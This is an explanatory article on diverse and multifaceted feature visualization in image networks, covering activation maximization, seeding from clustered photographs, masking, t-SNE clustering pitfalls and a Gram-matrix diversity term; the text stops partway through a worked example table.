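# Showing the several stimuli that activate a single unit: diverse and multifaceted feature visualization

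## What one optimized image of a unit leaves out

Feature visualization is a set of methods for finding out what the parts of an image network respond to. An image network takes in the pixels of a picture and computes an output, such as the name of the object shown, through many intermediate steps. The network learned the rules for these steps in training and nobody wrote them down, so researchers study a step by looking for pictures that produce a strong response there. They can search a collection of photographs or construct a picture from scratch by optimization. Optimization normally yields one picture for each part of the network, and that picture often represents only a small share of what the part responds to. Researchers therefore developed diverse, or multifaceted, feature visualization, which yields several pictures for each part. Its founding methods date from 2015 to 2018.

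### Units, channels and layers

An image network consists of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of learned weights, at every position of its input. Each filter produces one number at each position. A unit computes one of these numbers, called its response or activation, and a channel is the map of one filter's responses at all positions.

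*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) studied a close relative of AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. Its fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 units. The layers nearest the output are fully connected, so each unit draws on the whole preceding layer and has no spatial position. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each class of object in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used for training.

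### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the standard way of constructing a picture for a unit and named it activation maximization. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay as they are. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit for an image $x$, the aim is to find

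$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} a(x).$$

The condition $\lVert x\rVert=\rho$ fixes the overall strength of the pixel values, since otherwise the search could raise the activation merely by raising the contrast. The search starts from an image of random noise. The computer works out how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and then moves all pixels together in the direction that raises it:

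$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average norm of their training images after each step and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. In the first layer the input to a unit is a linear function of the pixels, and the result is simply a scaled copy of the unit's filter. Deeper units are nonlinear, and there the method guarantees no more than a local maximum. The core of the procedure has lasted: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same gradient step for single units and for channels.

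Optimization alone tends to fill the image with fine, noise-like patterns that strongly activate the unit but that people can't recognize. Later versions therefore add a regularizer, a penalty or smoothing step that keeps the image closer to natural ones. Yosinski and colleagues, for instance, blurred the image slightly every few steps.

The target can also be a whole channel, as it is for most of the images in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which set the style for much later work. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) preferred a single unit at a single position. An image that excites a channel everywhere at once is insensitive to shifts by construction, so it cannot show whether an individual unit tolerates them.

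### Facets, invariance and polysemantic units

A unit can respond strongly to pictures that look quite different. The main example in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) is the output unit for the class "grocery store". Photographs that activate it include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. Each visibly distinct kind of stimulus that strongly activates a unit is a facet of that unit. One optimized image can show one facet or blend several. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that blending explained much of the incoherence in earlier results. For example, the objective for a bell pepper unit doesn't specify which pepper to draw, so one area of the image may drift towards a red pepper and another towards a green one.

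Invariance means that a unit's response stays nearly constant while the stimulus changes in some respect, such as position, size or colour. The stimuli that activate such a unit form a continuous range, and an optimized image shows one point in it. A Stanford page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, which accompanies a 2010 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues, illustrates this with a unit whose best image is a small patch of stripes. Starting from that image, the researchers approximated the activation by a second-order Taylor expansion and looked for the directions in which it fell most slowly. Moving along those directions shifted, rotated or resized the stripes. Moving in the direction of steepest fall turned the edges of the stripes in opposite directions, so they were no longer parallel. The best image alone doesn't show which changes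 preserve the response and which reduce it most. Units with random weights sometimes had striped best images too, but the changes that reduced their activation least were mostly messy and fitted no clear type of invariance. Because the expansion describes the activation only near one optimum, it cannot find a facet far from it.

A polysemantic unit responds to several concepts that people regard as unrelated; *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. An optimized image of such a unit may show one concept and omit the rest, or show a mixture that matches none of them. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports such mixtures in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating network. For one channel, whose strongest real examples were dogs, cats and bears, optimization produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. It succeeded in raising the activation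 to 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but the image contained no recognizable object.

Several of these properties can occur together. Channel 151 in the fifth convolutional layer of the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied responds to human, lion and cat faces, and keeps responding when a face's scale, pose, lighting or surroundings change. Yosinski and colleagues found this range by watching the channel's response as they moved in front of a webcam and loaded photographs. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network must have learned to detect them because they help it recognize other things. The channel could be described as detecting one varied concept (faces) or several concepts, but a picture of a single human face would be a poor description in either case.

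### Restarting from different noise

The search begins from random noise, so an obvious remedy is to run it many times and collect the results. Erhan and colleagues foresaw that the runs might all reach the same pattern or might reach several local optima, which could all be displayed. They tested this on units in two kinds of three-layer network, deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, trained on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They used nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close to each other. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the image and could have many peaks.

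The same report found that on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged to a single optimum. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and small patches were simple enough for the method to work, but that larger images were not. Their experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about large convolutional networks.

Yosinski and colleagues wrote in 2015 that images optimized from different random starts carry information about a unit's invariances. A year later, however, three of the same researchers cited the convergence of random starts as a reason for seeking other methods. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) repeated that different starts often converge to similar results. The two positions are compatible if different starts change the details of an image but seldom reach a different facet.

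Images from different runs can also vary without showing different facets of a unit. For a second channel of Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* reports butterfly-like shapes at one stage of the image-generation process, but only noise that changed with the random seed at two other stages.

### Why maximization confuses simple and complex cells

Restarts can fail to show the wide range of images a unit responds to, even when the optimizer works as intended. Cadena and colleagues explain why with an example from the biology of vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex of cats, an early stage of visual processing. Both respond to stripes of a particular orientation and width. The usual test stimulus is a Gabor patch, a small set of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. Its phase, an angle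 $\varphi$, specifies where in the patch the light stripes fall, and changing it by 180° swaps light and dark.

A simple cell responds only near one phase. It approximately computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with a Gabor patch as the weights, and sets negative results to zero. If its filter has phase 0°, its response to a patch of phase $\varphi$ with matching orientation and width is proportional to $\max(0, \cos\varphi)$, which is largest at 0° and zero from 90° to 270°. A complex cell also requires the right orientation and width, but it responds about equally at every phase, wherever the stripes fall within the patch.

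There are two well-known models of how a complex cell could do this. The energy model uses two Gabor filters whose phases differ by 90°, squares their outputs and adds them. The two outputs are proportional to $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, so the sum is

$$\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1,$$

and the response is exactly the same at all phases. In Hubel and Wiesel's own model, the complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells that prefer different phases. Wherever the light stripes fall, some of these simple cells respond. If their weights and preferred phases are somewhat irregular, the total goes up and down a little as the phase changes. In the version that Cadena and colleagues built, it stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase and had one highest point.

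Activation maximization gives different results for the two models. Under the energy model, all phases activate the unit equally, so a search from random noise can stop at any of them. Several restarts may then return patches of different phases, which together reveal the invariance. Under the pooled model, one phase activates the unit slightly more than all others, so a search that starts elsewhere keeps moving until it reaches that phase. When Cadena and colleagues optimized six images for their pooled cell, four ended at the single best patch.

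For a simple cell, activation maximization also returns a single Gabor patch. Someone who saw only the optimized images could not tell the two cells apart, although one responds to a narrow range of phases and the other to all of them. The complex cell would lose less than 20% of its response at any other phase. Cadena and colleagues consider such imperfect invariance more likely in reality than the perfect invariance of the energy model, and there is no reason to expect units with trained weights to be perfectly regular. A better optimizer would make the problem worse, since more of the runs would find the one peak. The objective has to change to allow slightly weaker responses in exchange for variety, for example by adding a diversity term that rewards differences between the images in a batch.

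### What photographs can and cannot add

Photographs that activate a unit, usually called dataset examples, avoid several of these difficulties. They contain no optimization noise, and a large collection is likely to include more than one facet. Researchers can also use them to see what activates the unit moderately or weakly, which an optimized image never shows.

The common practice of looking only at the few strongest examples loses much of this advantage. For the face channel described above, the nine training-set patches with the highest activation all showed human faces, and none showed lions or cats. Another channel in the same layer responded most strongly to dog faces, but Yosinski and colleagues noticed that it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Its top nine photographs contained no flowers, whereas the optimized images showed them in part. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026),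 in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also object to any fixed cutoff. When strong responses are rare, most of the images that pass a threshold lie only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. They support this with a mathematical argument and a two-dimensional toy simulation. They classify activation maximization as having the opposite fault, because it seeks a single peak.

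The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. Neither that photograph nor more photographs of birds on branches can show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization has an advantage here because the image starts without any scene. If a branch appears without a bird, the branch raised the activation. This inference weakens as the regularizer becomes stronger, because a regularizer that favours realistic scenes may add a bird even if the unit does not respond to birds.

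Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, measured how often the confusion occurs in current networks. They studied features rather than single units. Features here are directions in a layer's activity that a second network had extracted. A language model described each feature from its five most activating images. For comparison, the researchers gave the vision network a blank white image, artificially added the feature to its activity and had the language model describe what it received. The language model described one feature as a bird perched on a branch when it used the photographs, and as a dense tangle of thin branches with berries when it used the intervention.

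Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. In InternVL3, one of the two models they tested, the photographs led to a description of an animal for 125 features that the intervention had identified as background. Because they chose these features for their disagreement, the count does not show how common this confusion is among features in general, and the descriptions based on photographs scored higher overall on most of their measures. When they covered every part of the photographs where the feature was inactive, the 125 cases fell to 19, so much of the confusion came from the surroundings of the active region. Covering the surroundings cannot help when the cause of the activation and something that usually appears with it occupy the same part of the picture.

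## Starting the optimization from clusters of real images

Photographs can show several facets of a unit, while optimization can help show which parts of a picture cause the response. The first methods for producing diverse sets combined the two by sorting photographs into groups and then optimizing an image for each group. Two papers, from 2015 and 2016, introduced this approach on AlexNet-type networks.

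### Masking part of the network

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) studied how an ImageNet network represents the variety within one class, such as the different kinds of picture it correctly labels "orange" or "pool table". Their network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, and the units of fc8 are the class units.

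Later accounts of their method differ. *Feature Visualization* describes clustering the network's activations and optimizing for the centroid, or average, of each cluster. Nguyen and colleagues describe masking part of the gradient's path back to the pixels, which matches the 2015 paper.

A unit in fc6 or fc7 outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. For any given image, some units are therefore on and the rest are off, and a mask records this as a list of ones and zeros. A unit that is off passes no gradient back. If $s_t$ is the score of class unit $t$, its gradient with respect to the image $x$ is

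$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x} = w_t^\top M_7 W_7 M_6 W_6 M_5\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the output of the last convolutional layer, $W_6$ and $W_7$ are the learned weights of fc6 and fc7, and $w_t$ contains the weights from fc7 to the class unit. The matrices $M_5$, $M_6$ and $M_7$ have the masks of the last convolutional layer, fc6 and fc7 on their diagonals.

In ordinary activation maximization, the current image alone determines these masks. Wei and colleagues added another. They clustered the fc7 responses to a class's training images into what they called styles, then applied one style's mask to fc7 throughout the optimization, so only the fc7 units active in that style could influence the pixels. The resulting pictures of a class differed in scale, viewing angle, colour, condition or content.

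The description in *Feature Visualization* may come from *mNeuron*, the accompanying code package by Wei, Zhou and colleagues. Its documentation describes a different method, which clusters the responses of a fully connected layer, picks the most active units of each cluster, and optimizes an image for their total activation. This is close to optimizing for a centroid. The objective no longer includes the class unit, so the image shows the typical activity of a cluster and is only indirect evidence of what activates the class unit.

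Masks can also isolate other kinds of variation. The output of the last convolutional layer has 6 × 6 positions, and Wei and colleagues unmasked only a small block of them at a time. For the class "terrier", they obtained a dog's head wherever the block lay. For "monastery", a high block gave domes, a central one gave windows and a low one gave doors.

During training, a technique called dropout switches off a random half of the units in fc6 and fc7 at each step, so the network has learned to work with many different subsets. Wei and colleagues also fixed a few such subsets as masks and optimized from two noise images for each. Changing the mask changed the pose, species, layout or scale of the object, and changing the noise mattered less. This fits the earlier finding that random restarts seldom reach a new facet. It also suggests that optimization can produce some variety without sorting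 photographs, although the test covered only a handful of masks and the results were compared by eye.

A mask changes the network under study. The optimized image maximizes the class score that arrives through the permitted units, so the complete network may respond to it less strongly than to an ordinary optimized image. The colours may not come from the network either, because Wei and colleagues penalized differences between patches of the image and the most similar patches in a database of photographs. For class units, they took these patches from photographs of the same class, so a natural orange hue could come from the database.

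Nguyen and colleagues counted this as the first method of multifaceted feature visualization, but objected that it had shown only two facets for each class unit and offered no systematic way to find the others.

### From a class of photographs to ten starting images

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues kept the network and the objective the same and varied only the image from which the search starts. A search from noise may produce muddled peppers because nothing specifies which kind to draw, so starting from an image that looks vaguely like green peppers on a plant might lead the search to that kind. They tested this on CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet.

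For a class unit, the method begins with all the training images of the class, about 1,300. It runs each image through the network and records its fc7 code, the list of 4,096 activations in the last layer before the class units. These codes are more useful than pixels for sorting photographs by content, because later layers can respond similarly to two pictures of shop fronts even when their pixels differ greatly. Codes from an early layer would tend to group images by colour and texture, whereas fc7 codes reflect objects and scenes more.

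Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 by keeping only the directions in which the codes vary most. This reduces the computation needed for the next step and removes many small differences between images.

The next step arranges the images on a flat map with t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding. If $z_i$ is the shortened code of image $i$, t-SNE first computes how strongly image $i$ counts image $j$ as a neighbour:

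$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_l\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each image so that it covers roughly as many neighbours as the user specifies. On the map, the affinity between two points $y_i$ and $y_j$ is proportional to $1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)$. The algorithm moves the points until the affinities on the map match those between the codes as closely as possible, so similar images end up close together.

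The standard k-means procedure divides the map into $k$ clusters. It places $k$ centroids, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Nguyen and colleagues chose $k = 10$ by hand. A larger $k$ gives more starting images and separates kinds of photograph that a smaller $k$ would group together.

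For each cluster, the method averages the 15 photographs nearest the centroid pixel by pixel. This produces a blurred image, or seed, that keeps the group's overall colours and layout. A single photograph would start the search from the accidental details of one scene, while averaging many more than 15 would lose the structure. Splitting 1,300 images into ten clusters gives 130 per cluster on average, so an average over 200 would often include photographs from outside the cluster. Nguyen and colleagues also tried using 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs and reported that 15 worked best, but they did not publish the comparison.

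Activation maximization then starts from each of the ten seeds instead of from noise, producing ten pictures. Two regularizers keep each picture smooth. After each step that raises the activation, the program searches for a nearby image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. It also works on a canvas slightly larger than the network's input and optimizes a randomly placed section of it each time, a technique called jitter.

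Hidden units have no class label to select images by, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images that most strongly activate the unit, out of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, which the network did not see in training. For units that cover only part of an image, they used patches the size of that part. They tried smaller selections, from 25 to 150 images, and saw no improvement. They took the codes from the unit's own layer. In a convolutional layer, the code consists of the activations of all channels at one position, which is 384 numbers in the third layer.

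The images of a class show how the class varies, whether or not each of them excites the class unit, while the most activating images show what excites the unit, whatever they depict. Anyone repeating the work must rebuild the selection and clustering from the written description, because the code that Nguyen and colleagues published includes ready-made seeds for two classes but not the program that computes them.

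### Facets of class units and of earlier layers

The pictures for each class unit vary in the same ways as the photographs. For the bell pepper unit, Nguyen and colleagues obtained a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. The movie theatre unit produced an auditorium with rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. Convertibles appeared in several colours, from the front and from behind. The bow tie unit produced a tie on a white background, one or two people wearing bow ties, and cats wearing them.

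Besides the shop front and the cashier, the set for the grocery store unit includes pictures that resemble rows of apples, artichokes or oranges. The network classified one of these pictures most confidently as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" second, although the optimization was meant to maximize the grocery store unit. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to the training photographs, many of which show piles of a single fruit under the label "grocery store". They expected that optimization without regularizers would have put the intended class first. The pictures therefore show stimuli that excite the unit, but not necessarily the strongest ones, and they can excite another class unit more.

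Nguyen and colleagues also found that facets become more distinct in later layers. In the first two convolutional layers, conv1 and conv2, a unit's pictures hardly differed. From conv3 upward they varied, at first slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of scene. One unit's pictures, for example, included a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches seen from afar. Nguyen and colleagues connected this trend with the greater invariance of later layers.

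The evidence for all of this is visual. They judged by eye whether two pictures showed different facets, and they hand-picked the hidden units, with four facets each, to illustrate variety. The trend across layers is plausible, but it rests on selected examples, which don't show how common multifaceted units are in any layer. Selection was less of a problem when they compared their image quality with that of older methods, because they used classes that earlier papers had already shown.

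The lack of facets is expected in conv1, where the best image is always a copy of the unit's filter, but it could be misleading in conv2. A conv2 unit may behave like the pooled model of a complex cell, and then all ten seeds could lead to the same peak and hide the unit's invariance.

The optimization still maximizes only the unit's activation, so different starting points lead to varied images only if the search stays near where it started. This happens when each facet has its own local maximum of activation, or when the search stops before leaving its starting facet.

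### When the search leaves its starting point

To examine this dependence, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the photographs of a class as before, picked two from different clusters, and made a series of eight blends between them. They then ran activation maximization from each blend. The resulting pictures could either mix both facets or keep one and lose the other.

For the ostrich unit, optimization started from blends of two photographs, one of ostrich heads against a blue sky and the other of distant ostriches on a grassy plain. It usually produced a picture of one type or the other rather than a mixture. Every local maximum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which gradient ascent reaches it. Each blend lies in one basin or the other, so a small change to a blend near the border can switch the type of picture produced.

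When the search began from a single unmixed photograph, it kept the general type of scene but redrew the animals and produced more than one ostrich, so it did more than sharpen the seed. This bears on why averaged seeds help, for which Nguyen and colleagues considered two explanations. The average may supply a colour layout that guides the search, or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, one or several of which the search recovers. The sudden choice between blended photographs is consistent with recovery. But the search often did not follow the outlines that remained visible in an average. A cheeseburger and a milk can, for example, came out smaller than their seeds suggested. Nguyen and colleagues regarded the question as open.

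If the colour layout is what matters, some of the background may come from the seed and be weak evidence of what the unit detects. For the milk can unit, optimization from an ordinary start, with a regularizer that favours the centre of the image, produced a can without surroundings. Optimization from an average image with a blurred brown area produced a can on a table. Nguyen and colleagues took the richer scenes as evidence that the network has learned the context of objects. The change from a brown blur to something like a table supports this interpretation. But the brown was already in the seed, and a region that hardly affects the unit will receive little gradient and may keep its original colour.

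Other series went less smoothly. One targeted the "fishing reel" unit and blended a photograph of an angler against water and sky into one of a fish on grass. The blends nearest the fish photograph led to pictures with additional fish but no additional reels, which suggests that the unit responds to fish, which often appear beside reels. Nguyen and colleagues had no explanation for why the first two images, which most resembled the angler photograph, led to a close-up of a reel, while the distant angler appeared only from the third image onward.

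The method failed completely on stuffed peppers. When the search started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced what looked like a whole pepper with inconsistent colouring. One of the ten clusters for the bell pepper unit consisted of stuffed peppers, and the method did not reproduce those either. Nguyen and colleagues offered three explanations. Stuffed and whole peppers look alike in many ways, including their shiny skin, so the seed may be too weak to keep the search near stuffed peppers. Whole peppers are much more common in the training images, so their basin of attraction may be larger and the gradients towards it steeper. Or the network may never have learned to connect the stuffing with the class, in which case the stuffing does not affect the unit's activation.

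The missing facet is a finding about the unit if the unit ignores stuffing, but a fault of the search if the basin is small. In their conclusion, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the method can reveal details a unit neglects. However, the fishing reel series shows that the search can miss a facet for which the unit has a suitable image, since the distant angler appeared when the search started from the third image but not from the first. A facet that disappears during optimization is therefore weak evidence that the unit ignores it. A direct test, which requires no optimization, would cover the stuffing in real photographs and measure the change in activation.

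The reverse happened with an ostrich unit, whose photographs included too much. The seeds came from the validation images that activated the unit most strongly, and whole clusters consisted of other birds or of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. Optimization from these seeds still produced ostriches. This is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't merely polish whatever seed it is given, but it also means that the optimized set doesn't represent every kind of photograph that activates the unit.

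It is unclear how strongly the unit responds to these other animals. The validation set has about 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, so however selective the unit is, roughly 950 or more of the 1,000 selected images must not be of ostriches. Many of them may activate it only moderately. But the size of the selection can't fully explain why images from other classes appear, because Nguyen and colleagues found that even the nine strongest images for a class unit usually included one from another class.

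Different seeds most often led to similar images in fc6 and fc7. One fc6 unit produced a yellow dog from seeds as different as a photocopier and a truck, and another, which seemed to respond to "something underwater", produced much the same mixture of turtle and diver each time. Nguyen and colleagues tried penalizing images whose codes moved away from the seed's code, but this brought no improvement in preliminary tests. Seeding cannot show whether the repeated image reflects a single preferred stimulus or a slightly higher peak that attracts every search.

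### How many clusters to use

The number of pictures in a set depends on $k$, and k-means returns $k$ clusters whether or not the photographs form distinct groups. If $k$ is too small, one seed may average red and green peppers. If it is too large, several seeds represent the same facet. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the largest cluster may contain the most typical images of the class, or may be a shapeless remainder that k-means failed to divide. Searches from different seeds can also converge, so ten seeds may give fewer than ten distinct pictures. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten clusters without estimating the true number of facets, and they called identifying that number automatically an important open question.

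Counting the islands on a t-SNE map is an unreliable way to find the number of clusters in the data. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) describes the difficulty of relating clusters in the plot to clusters in the original data. If the data has well-separated, roughly spherical clusters, the map is mathematically guaranteed to show them. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that a map can also show clusters when the data has no well-separated ones.

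Their argument follows from the formula for $p_{j|i}$. If every squared distance between two codes grows by the same constant $C$, the numerator and every term of the denominator shrink by the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The affinities and the map therefore stay the same. For example, suppose the squared distance between codes is 1 within each of two groups and 9 across them. Adding 100 makes these distances 101 and 109, which are nearly equal in relative terms, but t-SNE still draws the same two islands. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 2,638 measurements of gene activity in single cells, each described by 50 numbers, which is similar in form to the 1,300 shortened codes of an image class. They constructed a second dataset with much weaker clusters and an almost identical map.

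In one of their experiments, a single point placed at the average of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the separation between them on the map. In others, distant outliers ended up inside a cluster, so a photograph of an unusual facet could disappear among common ones. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presented real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Better optimization didn't solve the problem, because a map with a better score can show the clusters less clearly.

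These results cast more doubt on any count of facets than on the individual seeds. Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change which photographs are nearest neighbours, so 15 photographs around a centroid may still resemble one another even where the gaps on the map are misleading. Running k-means directly on the 50-number codes would avoid the map's distortion but would still require choosing $k$.

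The clusters can also reflect features to which the class unit gives little weight, because an fc7 code describes everything the network has registered in a photograph. Green peppers on a cutting board and green peppers against a dark background can form separate clusters because other units respond to the background. The codes are not enough to determine whether these are two facets of the pepper unit or one facet in two settings. Later work offers an alternative, density-based clustering of upstream contributions, which groups images by what drives the unit.

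### Later methods and the limits of the image collection

*Feature Visualization*, published a year after the seeding method, judged that the method had limited success. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues reaches much the same verdict on several methods for obtaining diversity, including this one, and adds that starting from average images relies on heuristics and extra settings. *Feature Visualization* does say that approaches that begin from a dataset can separate facets more naturally than a method that merely forces images to differ.

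Clustering is still used, but newer methods no longer depend on the starting image to constrain the search. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the objective instead. It optimizes a picture until the activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of selected reference images. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the new picture and of the references by size, pairs them by rank, and reduces the differences. A picture that repeats the same eye twenty times would have too many high activations to match the references well. For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit being studied, so that grass behind an animal counts for less.

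For polysemantic units in ResNet50, a later and much deeper network than CaffeNet, Görgün and colleagues divide 1,000 patches into clusters with k-means and use 50 reference images for a visualization. The references remain part of the objective until the end, whereas a seed image affects only the start. The search is therefore less free to drift from an unusual facet to a common one, but the result depends more closely on the photographs.

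VITAL's results for single visualizations are encouraging but mixed. Across 90 hidden units, VITAL compared each unit's response to the optimized pictures with its response to the 50 photographs that activate it most. The average score was 0.56, where 0.5 means that neither kind of image tends to produce the stronger response. A standard version of activation maximization scored 0.31. In a study with 58 participants, VITAL did better than the older methods, but participants had little confidence in the pictures for hidden units of ResNet50. These scores measure how well a picture represents its unit, not whether the clusters correspond to real facets.

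*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes another way to prevent drift. The method splits a polysemantic channel into several new channels that each respond to only one of its concepts, so ordinary optimization can visualize them separately. Moving towards a different concept during optimization then no longer increases the new channel's activation.

All of these approaches still depend on the image collection. Nguyen and colleagues noted that the seed images don't have to come from the network's own training set and can be any natural images that activate the unit. But the images must include the facet. Their survey notes that the space of possible images is vast, so a collection may lack many that would be informative about a unit. A facet can also be present but too rare. If only five photographs show it, an average over 15 includes at least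 ten that don't. The optimization may move away from its seed, but in the reported cases it moved towards common facets, such as whole peppers, rather than towards anything missing from the photographs. *Feature Visualization* also objects that facets found in one dataset may be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on different data.

Current work still assumes that a unit's different concepts appear among its strongest responses to the chosen images. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts in a polysemantic unit, starts from the places in a set of images where the unit responds most strongly. It counts positions within an image separately, so one photograph can contribute several concepts, and it also applies to vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. It misses any concept that is absent from the images or activates the unit too weakly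 to be selected.

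## Penalizing similar feature correlations within a batch

A program can generate a diverse set of images without starting from photographs by optimizing several images at once and adding a term to the objective that makes the images differ. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert proposed such a diversity term in *Feature Visualization* in 2017 and tried it on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Their term compares which features occur together in each image and lowers the batch's score when these combinations are similar across images.

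### How the term works

The method optimizes a batch of images, for example four, each starting from its own random noise. At every step, the program passes all of them through the network and reads the responses of one chosen layer. Let $F_i(p)$ be the response of channel $i$ at position $p$. The Gram matrix of an image is the table with the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p).$$

An entry $G_{ij}$ is large if channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes an entry as how often two features appear together. An entry also depends on the strength of the responses, so doubling the responses of one channel doubles its entries with all the others. Each diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ sums the squared responses of a single channel, so it measures how much of that channel's feature the image contains.

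To compare images $a$ and $b$, the program writes each matrix as one long list of numbers, $\mathrm{vec}(G)$, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$s_{ab} = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}.$$

The similarity is 1 if one list is a multiple of the other. The diversity term is the negative sum over all pairs, with each pair counted in both orders:

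$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b\neq a} s_{ab}.$$

The search then maximizes

$$\sum_a h(x_a) + \lambda C,$$

where $h(x_a)$ is the response of the channel under study to image $x_a$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search may give up for variety. Each image now follows the sum of two gradients. One raises the channel's response, and the other makes the image's Gram matrix less like those of the other images in the batch.

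Multiplying all responses to an image by the same number scales its Gram matrix but doesn't change the cosine, so the search can't make an image count as different just by making all the responses to it stronger or weaker. In GoogLeNet, as in most networks of its time, a step called ReLU sets negative responses to zero. All entries of the Gram matrix are therefore zero or positive, and the cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if no channel responds to both images.

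### The reverse of style transfer

The Gram matrix came into this field from texture synthesis. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) generated new images of a texture from a single sample. A texture looks much the same everywhere, so its description should leave out positions, and the Gram matrix does this by summing over them. They computed the sample's Gram matrices in several layers of VGG-19, another ImageNet network. Then they started from noise and changed the pixels until the new image's Gram matrices matched the sample's. The result contained the sample's local patterns in a new arrangement, and for natural textures it was often almost indistinguishable from the original.

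In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), the same three researchers applied the idea to paintings. Their program minimizes the sum of two losses. The content loss compares the new image with a photograph, position by position, in one layer. The style loss compares the new image's Gram matrices in five layers with those of a painting. A photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen became a picture of the same houses with the colours and brushwork of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. This technique is called style transfer.

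The diversity term uses the same matrices for the opposite purpose. The style transfer program in Lucid, the software library that readers can use to reproduce results from *Feature Visualization*, subtracts the difference between two Gram matrices from the score, whereas the diversity term subtracts their similarity. The documentation of Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, also describes the term as style transfer that penalizes similarity instead of encouraging it.

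The two uses also measure similarity differently. Gatys and colleagues used squared differences between the entries, which depend on the strength of the responses and so suit a search for a match. A search for variety could increase these differences without limit by strengthening the responses to one image. The cosine prevents this because it ignores the overall strength of the responses.

### An example with two channels and four positions

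The following table describes three images in a layer with two channels and four positions. Image B is image A shifted by one position, with the last value moved to the front.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | $G_{11}$ | $G_{12} = G_{21}$ | $G_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

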